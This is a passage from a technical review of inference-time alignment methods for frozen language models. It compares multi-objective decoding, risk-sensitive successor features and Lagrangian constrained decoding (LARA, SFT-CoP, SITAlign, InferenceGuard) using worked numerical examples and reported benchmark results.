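3. An algorithm searches for the weights that make the best achievable result as low as possible, which moves weight to the objectives with the lowest predicted rewards.
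4. RMOD keeps the candidate with the highest weighted sum.

This is useful when safety is one objective among many. On a dataset with five objectives, with Gemma 2 2B as the frozen model, equal weights improved the other objectives but reduced safety, while RMOD raised the safety score with little loss elsewhere. With up to ten objectives, RMOD still beat equal weights on the worst reward, but both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

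RMOD had a small advantage over equal weights when GPT-4o judged helpfulness and harmlessness. Based on the worse of the two for each response, RMOD beat the frozen model 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. Son and colleagues used 1,024 test prompts for this dataset, so each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

RMOD would also miss the compromise in the neighbour example. If the three answers are equally likely candidates, the worst-case weights are 0.5 and 0.5 by symmetry. The weighted sums are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so RMOD picks one of the two extreme answers. It protects the worst average score over possible answers rather than the worst score of the answer it gives.

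Blockwise decoding slows RMOD far more than the weight search does. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for ordinary blockwise decoding with fixed weights and 0.32 for the frozen model alone.

### Rewards on different scales

Weights reflect the relative importance of objectives only if the rewards have comparable scales. SF-Gen's Q-values do, because they are all negated probabilities, but the scores from reward models trained on preferences can have very different spreads. *Swiss-Knife* proves that an objective's influence in a weighted sum over a set of candidates is its weight times the spread of its scores. If privacy scores vary by 0.01 and politeness scores by 1, privacy has very little influence under equal weights.

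In Swiss-Knife's experiments, the typical spreads were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. The paper calculates that equal weights would give harmlessness 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%.

In Swiss-Knife, a 3-billion-parameter model proposes seven candidates for the next step of the response. Each objective has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared frozen model, which scores the candidates. To put all objectives on the same scale, Swiss-Knife subtracts the average of each objective's seven scores and divides by their standard deviation. It then adds up each candidate's scores using the operator's weights and compares the candidates in pairs in a five-round tournament. The final choice is random but favours candidates with good tournament results and high scores.

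Normalisation, the first part, makes the weights comparable. Pairwise comparison cancels any constant that a reward model adds to every candidate's score, but such a constant wouldn't change which candidate scores highest anyway. The paper reports that its tournament cut toxicity by 47% compared with a tournament that ignored uncertainty and decided matches deterministically, so the result doesn't show that comparing pairs is better than ranking by a weighted sum.

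Switching off normalisation lowered honesty by 0.246 and quality by 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, and left safety almost unchanged. This order is what we would expect from the spreads. However, the experiment also removed the scaling between the tournament results and the reward scores, which left the weights with almost no effect on the final choice. The spreads are therefore not the only possible cause of the drops.

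Normalisation also discards information that matters for safety. The least dangerous of seven dangerous candidates still gets a good score. If all seven candidates are safe instead, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones. The paper suggests using a threshold to exclude harmful candidates before the final choice.

Swiss-Knife had the best balance of quality, safety and honesty among six methods, scoring 0.797 against 0.750 for the frozen model. Part of this gain may come from using a different, instruction-tuned model to propose the candidates. MOD did worst, at 0.474, because it refused two thirds of the prompts.

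### Objectives written as instructions

All these methods need something trained for each objective. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, claim to need no training and no external reward model. The operator describes each objective in words, and MATO runs the frozen model with and without that description in the prompt. The reward for a token is

β · log(probability with the description / probability without it).

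This is the implicit reward from the tilted distribution, with a prompted model instead of a tuned one. The claim is accurate, but the reward can only be as good as the model's response to the instruction. If the model applies a privacy rule incorrectly, the reward contains the same error.

MATO adds up each objective's rewards over the text so far and moves weight to the objectives with lower totals. If two objectives start with equal weights and have totals of 1 and 0, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73 at the default setting. It then multiplies the prompted models' probabilities together, as MOD does with tuned models, and includes a version prompted with all the objectives at once. Finally, it makes 80 small adjustments that amplify the difference from the unprompted model.

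An objective can have a low total because it is irrelevant to the prompt, even if the text doesn't neglect it. For a question about baking, a "no threats" instruction hardly changes any probability, so its total stays near zero. If "be friendly" has a positive total, MATO will shift weight to "no threats", even though the model wouldn't have made any threats. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't establish that the rewards are accurate or comparable across objectives.

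In the main test, each of 945 questions came with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table gives the percentage of responses that scored at least 3 on all four.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences stated | 43 | 34 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 70 | 66 |
| OPAD (amplifies the effect of one combined prompt) | 74 | 68 |
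| MATO | 75 | 73 |

Most of the improvement comes from stating the preferences. MATO adds another 5 to 7 points and responds better to changes in the weights, but takes 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a single fine-tuned model. The preferences were general personal ones, and the separate test of changing weights used helpfulness and humour, so neither experiment shows that MATO can enforce a safety rule.

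### The cost of each change

| Method | Adding an objective | Removing one | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF-Gen | fit 64 weights, if the features can express it | drop its weights | not offered |
| MOD | fine-tune another model and run it at every token | drop the model | yes |
| MAVIS | train a small value model, possibly over several rounds | drop the value model | yes |
| RMOD | train a value function | drop the value function | no, the algorithm sets the weights |
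| Swiss-Knife | train an adapter | drop the adapter | yes, with little measured effect |
| MATO | write a description, then run the model once more per token | delete the description | yes, but the weights shift during writing |

None of these changes requires retraining the components for the other objectives, but the time they take differs widely. Luo and colleagues needed 131 hours to train MOD's models for helpfulness and humour. Swiss-Knife can swap a trained adapter in 0.05 milliseconds, but each active adapter slows text generation. It produced 4.8 tokens per second with one adapter and 2.1 with three, compared with 24.5 for the frozen model.

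In methods whose weights must add up to one, removing an objective has the side effect of strengthening the others. If three objectives have a weight of one third each and the operator removes one, the other two rise to one half, so each counts 50% more than before. With MOD, the operator can easily avoid this by giving the removed model's weight to the frozen model. Under MOD's formula, the other objectives then stay exactly as strong as they were.

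Swiss-Knife's results include a direct test of removal, since some settings give one objective a weight of zero. Going from three equally weighted objectives to two changed the scores of the remaining objectives by at most 0.020, and the largest fall was 0.014. But removing an objective had no clear effect on the behaviour it was supposed to control. Safety was 0.962 without the harmlessness objective and 0.960 with it, and honesty was 0.694 without the honesty objective and 0.685 with it.

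## Safety criteria that no weighted sum expresses

Most combination rules start from a separate forecast for each objective. With successor features, these forecasts all come from ψ, the expected value of each feature. But some safety rules depend on how often several faults occur in the same text, or how bad the worst texts are, and ψ doesn't contain this information.

### Two tokens with the same successor features

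In the worked example, tokens A and B have the same successor features, but after A the toxic texts are also the leaking ones, while after B no text has both faults.

| Token | ψ = (toxic, leaking) | At least one fault | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.1) | 10% | 10% |
| B | (0.1, 0.1) | 20% | 0% |
| C | (0.3, 0) | 30% | 0% |

A publisher who must withdraw every text with one or more faults should prefer A to B. A forum operator may worry mainly about insults that appear next to the target's home address, which readers could use to harass that person. This operator should prefer B.

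A and B have the same Q under every w, so no choice of weights can express either preference. SF-Gen's minimum is −0.1 for both tokens, so it can't separate them either, and neither can any other formula that uses only ψ.

A weighted sum can't match these rules exactly, and we can calculate its minimum error. Suppose the reward is −1 for a text that is both toxic and leaking, and 0 otherwise. Under any weighted sum, even with a constant added, a clean text and a text with both faults have the same total reward as a text that is only toxic and a text that is only leaking. Under the rule, those totals are −1 and 0. The errors on the four texts must account for this difference of 1, so at least one error is 0.25 or more. The same calculation applies to a rule that penalizes any fault. At β = 0.1, errors of 0.25 in opposite directions could change the odds between two tokens by a factor of 148.

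### Features, totals and frequencies

A safety criterion can be nonlinear in different places:

- **In the reward as a function of the features.** The rule about insults next to an address is an example. So is any rule with an exception, such as allowing drug doses only in texts that also warn about overdoses.
- **In the total over a text.** One personal detail may be harmless while three together identify someone, so an operator might set a budget of two. Suppose every text after one token contains exactly one detail, while after another token a third of the texts contain three and the rest none. The expected count is 1 for both tokens, but only the second ever breaks the budget.
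- **In the distribution across texts.** An operator may want to limit the average harm of the worst 1% of replies. A single reply doesn't reveal whether it belongs to that 1%, because this depends on the other replies.

For text, a budget is just another nonlinear reward. If the features describe only the finished text y, they are zero at every earlier step. Let g be the rule that turns a total into a reward. Then

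g(φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_T) = g(0 + 0 + … + φ(y)) = g(φ(y)).

We can measure features that appear during writing, such as personal details, by counting them at the end, because the finished text contains every step. A robot's current position, by contrast, may not show how much of a budget it has already used.

Criteria about the distribution across texts can't be rewritten as the expected value of a fixed score for each text. Suppose one model always writes replies with a cost of 0 and another always writes replies with a cost of 1. The average cost of the worst 10% of replies is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. It is also 1 for a third model that writes like the first model 90% of the time and like the second 10% of the time. If this average were the expected value of a fixed score, it would be 0.1 for the third model.

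### Adding product features

The simplest way to separate A from B is to add a feature that is 1 when both faults occur and 0 otherwise. It is the product of the other two features, and we can write its expected value as ψ₁₂. Adding ψ₁ and ψ₂ counts texts with both faults twice, so

P(at least one fault) = ψ₁ + ψ₂ − ψ₁₂.

Both rules are now weighted sums:

| Penalised texts | Weights (toxic, leaking, both) | Q for A | Q for B | Q for C |
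|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fault | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Both faults | (0, 0, −1) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weight in the first row cancels the double penalty for a text with both faults. It also makes removing an objective riskier. If an operator deletes only the toxicity weight, the weights become (0, −1, 1), and a leak in a toxic text is no longer penalized. The correct weights are (0, −1, 0). With seven objectives and all their products, each objective appears in 64 of the 127 weights, so software would have to recalculate the weights from the rule.

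Any rule over k yes/no features can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of at most 2^k − 1 features built from them. The table shows how many numbers a component must predict for each token.

| Yes/no features | Each feature alone | With products of pairs | With all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 28 | 127 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

An operator who knows the rule in advance needs only one extra feature, such as "at least one fault". The large numbers of features matter when the rule is unknown, which is when modularity is most useful.

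Products are also harder to learn because combinations are rare. If toxicity and leaks each occur in 1% of texts and are independent, both occur in one text in 10,000. A training set of 10,000 texts would have a 37% chance of containing no text with both.

### Learning the probabilities of feature combinations

Instead of choosing products, a component can learn how often each combination of features occurs. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda store this in a function ξ (xi), the expected discounted number of times each feature vector will occur under a fixed policy. The value for any reward function R is then

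Q(s, a) = Σ R(φ) · ξ(s, a, φ),

where the sum runs over all feature vectors. For features of the finished text, ξ is a row of the worked example's first table. After A, it is 0.9 for clean texts and 0.1 for texts with both faults. An operator can replace R with any rule about toxicity and leaks without relearning ξ, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, as it does with products.

Their main experiment used a simulated agent that collected objects in four rooms over 300 tasks. Objects had a colour and a shape, and in the nonlinear tasks each combination had its own random reward, such as 0.23 for an orange box and 0.76 for a blue box. Ordinary successor features had to use the best linear approximation of these rewards. They did about as well as ξ when the approximation was good, but earned less than half as much when it was poor. When the agents also had to learn the features,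 the two methods performed similarly. This weakens the case for using ξ with language models, where features such as SF-Gen's are usually learned.

In a second experiment, an agent drove around a 2D plane and its reward depended on its distances to three markers. The researchers divided each distance into 11 ranges and learned a separate distribution for each marker, which avoided storing every combination of ranges. This beat ordinary successor features, which did worse than learning each task from scratch. However, separate distributions are enough only if the reward is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Using them here would make tokens A and B tie again, because each fault taken alone has the same distribution after both tokens. Storing all combinations would take 1,331 cells for three features and more than 10⁶⁶ for SF-Gen's 64.

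ξ also adds up occurrences over time without recording which ones belong to the same text. It can therefore enforce the budget on personal details only if the final count is itself a feature.

### Keeping whole futures

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) avoids this loss by keeping possible futures separate. Its example is a policy in a T-shaped maze that turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. An ordinary successor representation averages the three futures, while the paper's distributional successor measure stores each one with its probability and the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state.

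Applying a reward function to each future gives its total reward, and these totals form a distribution. An operator can use this distribution to calculate the average, the chance of exceeding a budget, or the average of the worst outcomes. The reward function doesn't have to be specified during training, but it must be a fixed function of the state, and the forecasts still describe one fixed policy.

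Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the measure with a set of equally weighted generative models, each of which produces states from one possible future. They tested this method on a windy grid and a simulated pendulum. For new reward functions, its predicted distributions were more accurate than those from three other methods, including step-by-step simulation with a learned model of the environment. In one test on the grid, it correctly identified which of two policies had the better average reward and that the other had the better average over the worst 40% of outcomes.

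These papers did not test ξ or the distributional successor measure on a language model. The distributional successor measure would be less useful there than on the grid and the pendulum, where simulation did badly when errors in the learned model accumulated. Sampling from a frozen language model avoids such errors because it gives exactly the continuations the model would write. An operator could sample a few hundred continuations of a partial text, record their features and apply any rule to them, but doing this at every token would be extremely slow.

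A learned version would be faster but might miss rare failures. With 50 equally weighted models, each represents 2% of the probability, which is far too coarse to capture a failure that occurs in one text in a thousand. Q♯ learns a distribution for a language model, but only of one fixed total reward.

### Keeping means and variances

A cheaper option is to store ψ and the features' covariance matrix, Σ. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, score an action by its mean reward minus a charge for variance:

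ψ·w − (ρ/2) · wᵀΣw,

where a larger ρ means more caution. Like ψ·w, this takes only a few multiplications for a new w.

With w = (−1, −1), the variance of the reward is 0.36 after A and 0.16 after B. At ρ = 1, A scores −0.38 and B scores −0.28, so B is better. The soft value is higher for A because later steering can select the good continuations, but the variance is a risk if the stored policy generates the rest without steering.

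For two yes/no features, Σ also gives how often both faults occur, because the covariance is ψ₁₂ − ψ₁ψ₂. This covariance is 0.09 for A and −0.01 for B. With three features, the probabilities of single faults and pairs don't determine the chance of at least one fault. Suppose four equally likely texts follow each of two tokens. After the first token, one text is clean and each of the others has a different pair of faults. After the second, one text has all three faults and each of the others has a different single fault. Each fault has a probability of 50% and each pair 25% after either token, but the chance of at least one fault is 75% after the first and 100% after the second.

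Gimelfarb and colleagues tested their method in four rooms with traps that occasionally went off, ending the episode with a penalty. Over 128 tasks, the cautious agent collected less reward than one with ordinary successor features. But it failed less often as the tasks went on, while the other agent failed slightly more often. Using the method, a simulated robot arm also failed much less often on eight targets it had not trained on.

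For the arm, they used neural networks and modelled each feature's distribution separately, because learning the joint distribution would have taken too much computation. This sets the covariances between features to zero, so A and B would both have a variance of 0.18 and tie again. With SF-Gen's 64 features, Σ would have 2,080 distinct entries for each possible next token, so anyone applying the method to a language model would also be tempted to leave the covariances out.

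Variance can also miss danger. If every text after some token leaks private data, the variance is zero. The mean detects this case, and *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) limits an expected total partly to cover risks that variance misses. Both papers used grids and simulated robots, not language models.

### Rare, severe failures

The expected total cost can look safe even when a few replies are extremely harmful. Suppose one model gives rude replies, each with a cost of 1, 10% of the time. Another is always polite but gives lethal advice, with a cost of 100, in one of every 2,000 replies.

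| Model | Average cost | Average of worst 10% | Average of worst 1% | Average of worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often rude | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rarely lethal | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |

Both models meet a limit of 0.1 on expected cost, and the lethal one looks twice as safe on average. The average of the worst 10% of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), has the same problem here. CVaR reveals the danger only when the tail is small enough, so an operator has to choose a tail that matches how rare the harm is.

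A strict worst-case criterion avoids this choice but is useless for most steered models. Tilting multiplies each text's probability by a positive number, so the steered model can still write any text the frozen model could, including the most harmful one.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, work with tail averages and related criteria. They rank a model's replies from least to most costly and let c(q) be the cost at position q, where q runs from 0 to 1. A spectral risk measure is

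∫ v(q) · c(q) dq,

where v(q) is the weight for that position. Equal weights give the ordinary average. A weight of 10 on the last tenth and 0 elsewhere gives the average of the worst 10%. These weights apply to positions in the ranking, so they are different from the feature weights w.

The training method RAD compares the ranked costs of the tuned model with those of the starting model. Ideally, the tuned model would have a lower or equal cost at every rank, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. RAD instead adds up the weighted cost reductions and requires the total to reach 10.

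This requirement ignores positions where the cost has risen. With equal weights, a model could meet it by lowering the cost of its mildest 90% of replies by 12 points each, even if its worst replies became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on these increases disappearing, and say the increases typically approach zero near the end of training.

They tested RAD by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B, and compared it with Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes a model for helpfulness under a limit on expected cost. The cost model used in training also judged the replies:

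- The starting model's replies were safe 55% of the time, Safe RLHF's 93% and those of RAD with equal weights 92%.
- RAD with all its weight on the worst 10% reached 97%. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but the average of its worst 10% was lower.
- This tail-weighted model did worse than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, according to the reward model.

Choosing the model with the lowest average cost would therefore have favored Safe RLHF over the tail-weighted model, which gave fewer unsafe replies and had less severe worst cases. The tail-weighted model's advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged it less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

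RAD changes the model's weights, and a different v requires more training. In their paper on inference-time alignment, Chittepu and colleagues keep the model frozen but limit only the expected cost. A standard identity suggests how a component for a frozen model could target the tail instead. The average cost of the worst fraction q of texts is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + E[max(c − t, 0)] / q.

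For a fixed t, max(c − t, 0) is an ordinary cost for a finished text, so value-guided decoding could use it. The operator would search for the best t on a sample of steered texts, since they can't tell from one reply where the tail begins. But if one reply in 2,000 contains lethal advice, a sample of 1,000 replies has a 61% chance of containing none, and the operator would need about 6,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

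## Safety as a constraint with a calibrated threshold

Operators often know how much harm they can accept, but not which penalty will keep harm within that limit. For example, a forum operator might accept insults in at most 2% of replies. If this limit is set as a constraint, an algorithm finds the penalty. In a weighted sum, the operator has to guess the penalty, and it may no longer keep insults under 2% when another objective changes.

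### From a limit to a weight

Let r be a reward for helpfulness, c a cost for harm, and τ (tau) the limit on the average cost. The problem is to

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(y)] ≤ τ.

The standard approach replaces the limit with a charge. For a number λ (lambda) that is zero or more, known as a Lagrange multiplier, define

L(π, λ) = E[r(y) − λ · c(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λτ.

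For a fixed λ the last term is constant, so this is the earlier problem with r − λc as the reward, and the tilted distribution solves it. λ is the amount of helpfulness that offsets one unit of harm. The right λ is the smallest one at which the tilted distribution meets the limit.

Suppose the frozen model breaks a rule in 10% of its texts, each violation costs 1, and all texts are equally helpful. Tilting multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−λ/β). A 2% limit requires these odds to fall from 1/9 to 1/49, so λ is log(49/9), or 1.69, at β = 1. Other situations need a different λ for the same limit:

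| Situation | λ for a 2% limit |
|---|---|
| Frozen model breaks the rule in 10% of texts, β = 1 | 1.69 |
| Violating texts also score 1 higher on helpfulness | 2.69 |
| Frozen model breaks the rule in 30% of texts | 3.04 |
| Frozen model breaks the rule in 1% of texts | 0 |
| 10% of texts again, but β = 0.1 | 0.17 |

Changing the prompts has the same effect as changing the model. Suppose one prompt in ten is hazardous, and the frozen model breaks the rule in 60% of its replies to those prompts and never in its replies to others. A λ of 1.79 lowers the 60% to 20%, so 2% of all replies break the rule. If half the prompts become hazardous, the same λ lets 10% of all replies break it. Even before that change, the limit holds only on average, since one in five replies to a hazardous prompt breaks the rule.

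Recomputing λ whenever the objectives change also keeps the limits in force when an objective is removed. In the worked example, removing the toxicity penalty raised the leak rate after token A from 1.5% to 3.9%. With a 1.5% limit on leaks, recomputing would raise the leak weight from 1 to 2 and hold the leak rate at 1.5%. After token B, the leak weight could fall to 0.93.

### SFT-CoP

Feng and colleagues combined constraints with successor features in a method called SFT-CoP. Each task has two weight vectors over the same features, w_r for reward and w_c for safety. Their safety score is higher for safer behaviour, so the constraint is that its expected total, V_c, must be at least τ. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

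ψᵢ(s, a) · (w_r + λw_c)

across all its stored policies i.

They also bound the loss from reusing old policies. Let λ* be the ideal multiplier for the new task, λ̂ the agent's estimate of it, and ε the largest error in the stored values. For a stored task with weights w_r′ and w_c′ and ideal multiplier λ′, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max‖w_r − w_r′‖ + φ_max‖λ*w_c − λ′w_c′‖ + |λ* − λ̂| + ε(1 + λ̂)) + 2τ|λ* − λ′|.

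The loss is therefore small if the estimates are accurate and some stored task has a similar reward, safety rule and safety multiplier. But this is a loss in the combined score, which is the reward value plus the multiplier times (V_c − τ), so the bound doesn't limit how far safety can fall below the threshold. If the multiplier λ̂ is 0, the new policy's score leaves out safety, so a policy can satisfy the bound while breaking the constraint.

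To estimate λ without training on the new task, SFT-CoP uses the stored policies' reward values V_r and safety values V_c:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Pick the stored policy with the highest V_r + λ(V_c − τ).
3. Replace λ with λ − η(V_c − τ), or with zero if that is negative. The step size η shrinks over time.
4. Repeat from step 2.

λ rises whenever the chosen policy is less safe than the limit requires. However, Feng and colleagues print V_r − τ instead of V_c − τ in the third step. The same expression appears in their main equation, their algorithm and their proof, but it must be a mistake, because the derivative of V_r + λ(V_c − τ) with respect to λ is V_c − τ. Suppose the chosen policy has a reward value of 5 and a safety value of 0.4, and the threshold is 0.9. The correct update raises λ by 0.5η. The printed one would lower it by 4.1η, so λ would stay at zero and the agent would ignore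 safety. Their experiments probably used the correct version, since estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at zero.

They tested SFT-CoP in three simulations, the first two adapted from earlier work on successor features:

- **Four rooms with traps.** Estimating λ gave fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Estimating it less often led to more failures, but still fewer than with a fixed λ.
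- **A robot arm.** The arm had to reach targets while avoiding unsafe regions.
- **A mobile robot.** It could press two buttons on its way to a goal, one of them inside a trap.

SFT-CoP generally had fewer failures than ordinary successor features, the variance-based method of Gimelfarb and colleagues, and two methods that learned each task from scratch. Most of its failures in the four rooms came from random exploration, and they almost stopped when the researchers switched exploration off. When the traps went off only occasionally, SFT-CoP was about as safe as the variance-based method.

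SFT-CoP's guarantee applies to the expected total from the current state onward, not to each episode. It also doesn't transfer directly to a single frozen model. The search for λ converges only if some random mixture of the stored policies meets the limit. With one stored policy there is nothing to mix, so λ settles at zero if that policy meets the limit and grows forever if it doesn't.

### LARA

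LARA (Lagrangian reward augmentation), from Chittepu and colleagues' paper on inference-time alignment, avoids this problem because tilting a frozen model gives a different policy for every λ. Substituting the tilted distribution into L leaves a function of λ alone, called the dual:

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_y[exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)]] + λτ.

The inner average is over the frozen model's responses y to a prompt x, and the outer one is over prompts. The first term is therefore the soft value of r − λc, averaged over prompts. The best λ is the one that minimises g, and two derivatives show how to find it:

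g′(λ) = τ − (expected cost under the tilted distribution for λ),

g″(λ) = (variance of the cost under that distribution, averaged over prompts)/β.

A variance is never negative, so g is convex and the expected cost can only fall or stay level as λ rises. At the minimum, either the expected cost is exactly τ, or λ is zero because the limit holds without a penalty. The search is simple:

1. Take 2,000 calibration prompts, let the frozen model write 20 responses to each, and score every response for reward and cost.
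2. Try a λ in the middle of the allowed range. Weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β) and compute the average cost.
3. If the cost is above τ, continue in the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue in the lower half.
4. When the range is small enough, give r − λc to any decoding method as its reward.

Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data, which takes about two minutes, and use the 97.5th percentile of the results as a cautious λ. This accounts for chance variation among similar prompts but gives little protection if users start asking for different things.

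With LARA, changing the limit requires only another search, and changing the cost model requires only new scores for the stored responses. Changing the frozen model also requires new responses. However, LARA handles only one cost. Limits on both toxicity and leaks would each need their own multiplier, and the two multipliers would have to be found together because each penalty affects both rates. The dual problem would still be convex, but a binary search over one number would no longer be enough to solve it.

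Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The theorem is too loose to justify using 20 responses per prompt, because its conditions require at least 9.5 million when rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers λ from 0 to 1. The actual error may be far smaller than the theorem's bound.

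### Whether Best-of-N meets the limit

With a correctly estimated λ, the tilted distribution over whole responses meets the limit exactly. Token-level decoders only approximate this distribution, so Chittepu and colleagues call λ a heuristic for these decoders. Best-of-N generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest r − λc. Chittepu and colleagues say that for this method, λ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem.

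Best-of-N scores complete responses, but it doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. It has no β and always picks the top-scoring response instead of sampling in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β). Suppose the frozen model breaks a rule in 10% of its texts, violating texts score 1 higher on helpfulness, and the limit is 12%. At β = 1, the dual gives λ = 0.80, and the tilted distribution breaks the rule in 12% of texts. But a violating text still scores 0.20 higher than a clean one, so Best-of-20 picks a violating text whenever the 20 include one, which happens 88% of the time. With λ just above 1, clean texts would score higher, and the violation rate would drop to almost zero.

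Real scores vary more than this, so the jump is more gradual. Chittepu and colleagues tested several limits with Llama-3.2-3B and Best-of-20. Lower costs indicate safer output, and costs can be negative.

| Limit τ | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

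Best-of-20 met every achievable limit, usually with a margin of about 0.13. This is good evidence that the calibration works for this model and these prompts, but the result is experimental and doesn't follow from the theory. Chittepu and colleagues warn that N should be at least the number of calibration responses per prompt. The exact solution doesn't involve N, so this warning also implies that Best-of-N only approximates it.

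The last two rows show the limits of choosing among the frozen model's own responses. Even if the system always picks the least harmful of 20 responses, the average harm score can't fall below a certain level, and the penalty on harm rises steeply as the threshold approaches that level.

### LARA against fine-tuning

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, which Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned to follow instructions and then froze. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The limit was lower for Llama (−4) than for Qwen (0.8) because Llama's responses already had a low average cost. The calibrated λ was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen, so a penalty tuned for one would not have suited the other.

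They compared LARA with Safe RLHF, which solves the same constrained problem by fine-tuning, and SafeDPO, which fine-tunes directly on preference data adapted for safety. For Llama, separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models judged the responses to 1,024 test prompts:

- Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.
- Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ was the best method for a frozen model. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless.
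- Without a penalty, Best-of-20 gave very harmful responses. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 made it less helpful and hardly any safer.
- Token-level methods were more harmless than the unguided model but less helpful. Controlled Decoding was the most harmless of them.

GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its scores for Best-of-20 barely changed with λ. To explain this, Chittepu and colleagues measured the correlation between each judge's helpfulness and harmlessness scores across all methods. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishes between the two qualities, so a gain in harmlessness and a loss in helpfulness cancel out.

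This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GPT-4o-mini gave all three token-level methods higher harmlessness scores as λ rose, so its scores can reflect the effect of a larger penalty. Best-of-20 may instead have found responses that score well on the cost models but not much higher on GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness rating. Human ratings would help to decide between these explanations.

### A limit at every token

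LARA uses one λ for all prompts. SITAlign, from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), instead computes a new λ at every token. It maximises one main reward while keeping other rewards above thresholds. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, which holds that people often look for a good enough option instead of the best one.

The researchers scored responses with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0 and set the harmlessness threshold at −12, because GPT-4 judged more than 90% of responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. A response that passes can therefore still be harmful.

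At each step, SITAlign takes 10 candidate tokens and samples completions to estimate the rewards each token leads to. It then looks for multipliers λ that keep the average secondary reward above its threshold. Solving for λ exactly at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around λ = 0. The approximation can miss the threshold by a wide margin. Suppose 10% of the next-token probability is on tokens that always lead to a violation, and the limit on violations is 2%. At β = 1 the correct λ is 1.69, but a quadratic approximation of the dual gives 0.89, which leaves a violation rate of 4.4%.

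If all its estimates were exact, SITAlign would meet the threshold on average for each prompt. This is stricter than averaging across prompts, as LARA does, but individual responses can still fall below the threshold. For example, an average of −12 could come from equal numbers of responses at −2 and −22. Like those in SFT-CoP, the theoretical bounds in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* apply to the combined score, so they don't bound the violations.

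In the main experiment, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, which combines separately tuned models. But MOD had the higher rate for harmlessness. The researchers had set SITAlign's harmlessness target at a 50% win-or-tie rate against the baseline model. At that rate, the baseline's response is more harmless half the time. MOD might have been more helpful with a smaller weight on harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that thresholds work better than weights.

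### A budget for each response

A limit on each response needs a different approach, because the tilted distribution gives every text that the frozen model could write some probability, however large λ is. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, propose a method called InferenceGuard that adds the remaining safety budget to the state. If d is the total budget and cₜ the cost of step t, then without discounting the budget evolves as

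z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

Once the budget reaches zero, the response receives an infinite penalty. This budget can distinguish between the two tokens in the earlier example about personal details, even though they have the same expected count.

If a policy had any chance of exceeding the budget, its expected penalty would be infinite. So if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one. This guarantee applies to each response, but only if a safe policy exists and the system finds it.

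In practice, InferenceGuard replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches among samples:

1. The frozen model writes 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. A critic with about 0.7 billion parameters predicts whether each candidate will finish within the budget and how helpful the finished response will be.
3. The system keeps the best quarter and extends them. If no candidate looks safe, it tries once more and avoids the tokens that it has already tried at each position.

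If the second attempt also fails, the system continues with unsafe candidates, so the guarantee no longer applies. The table shows results for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, with a budget of 10.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Best of 500 with λ = 5 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
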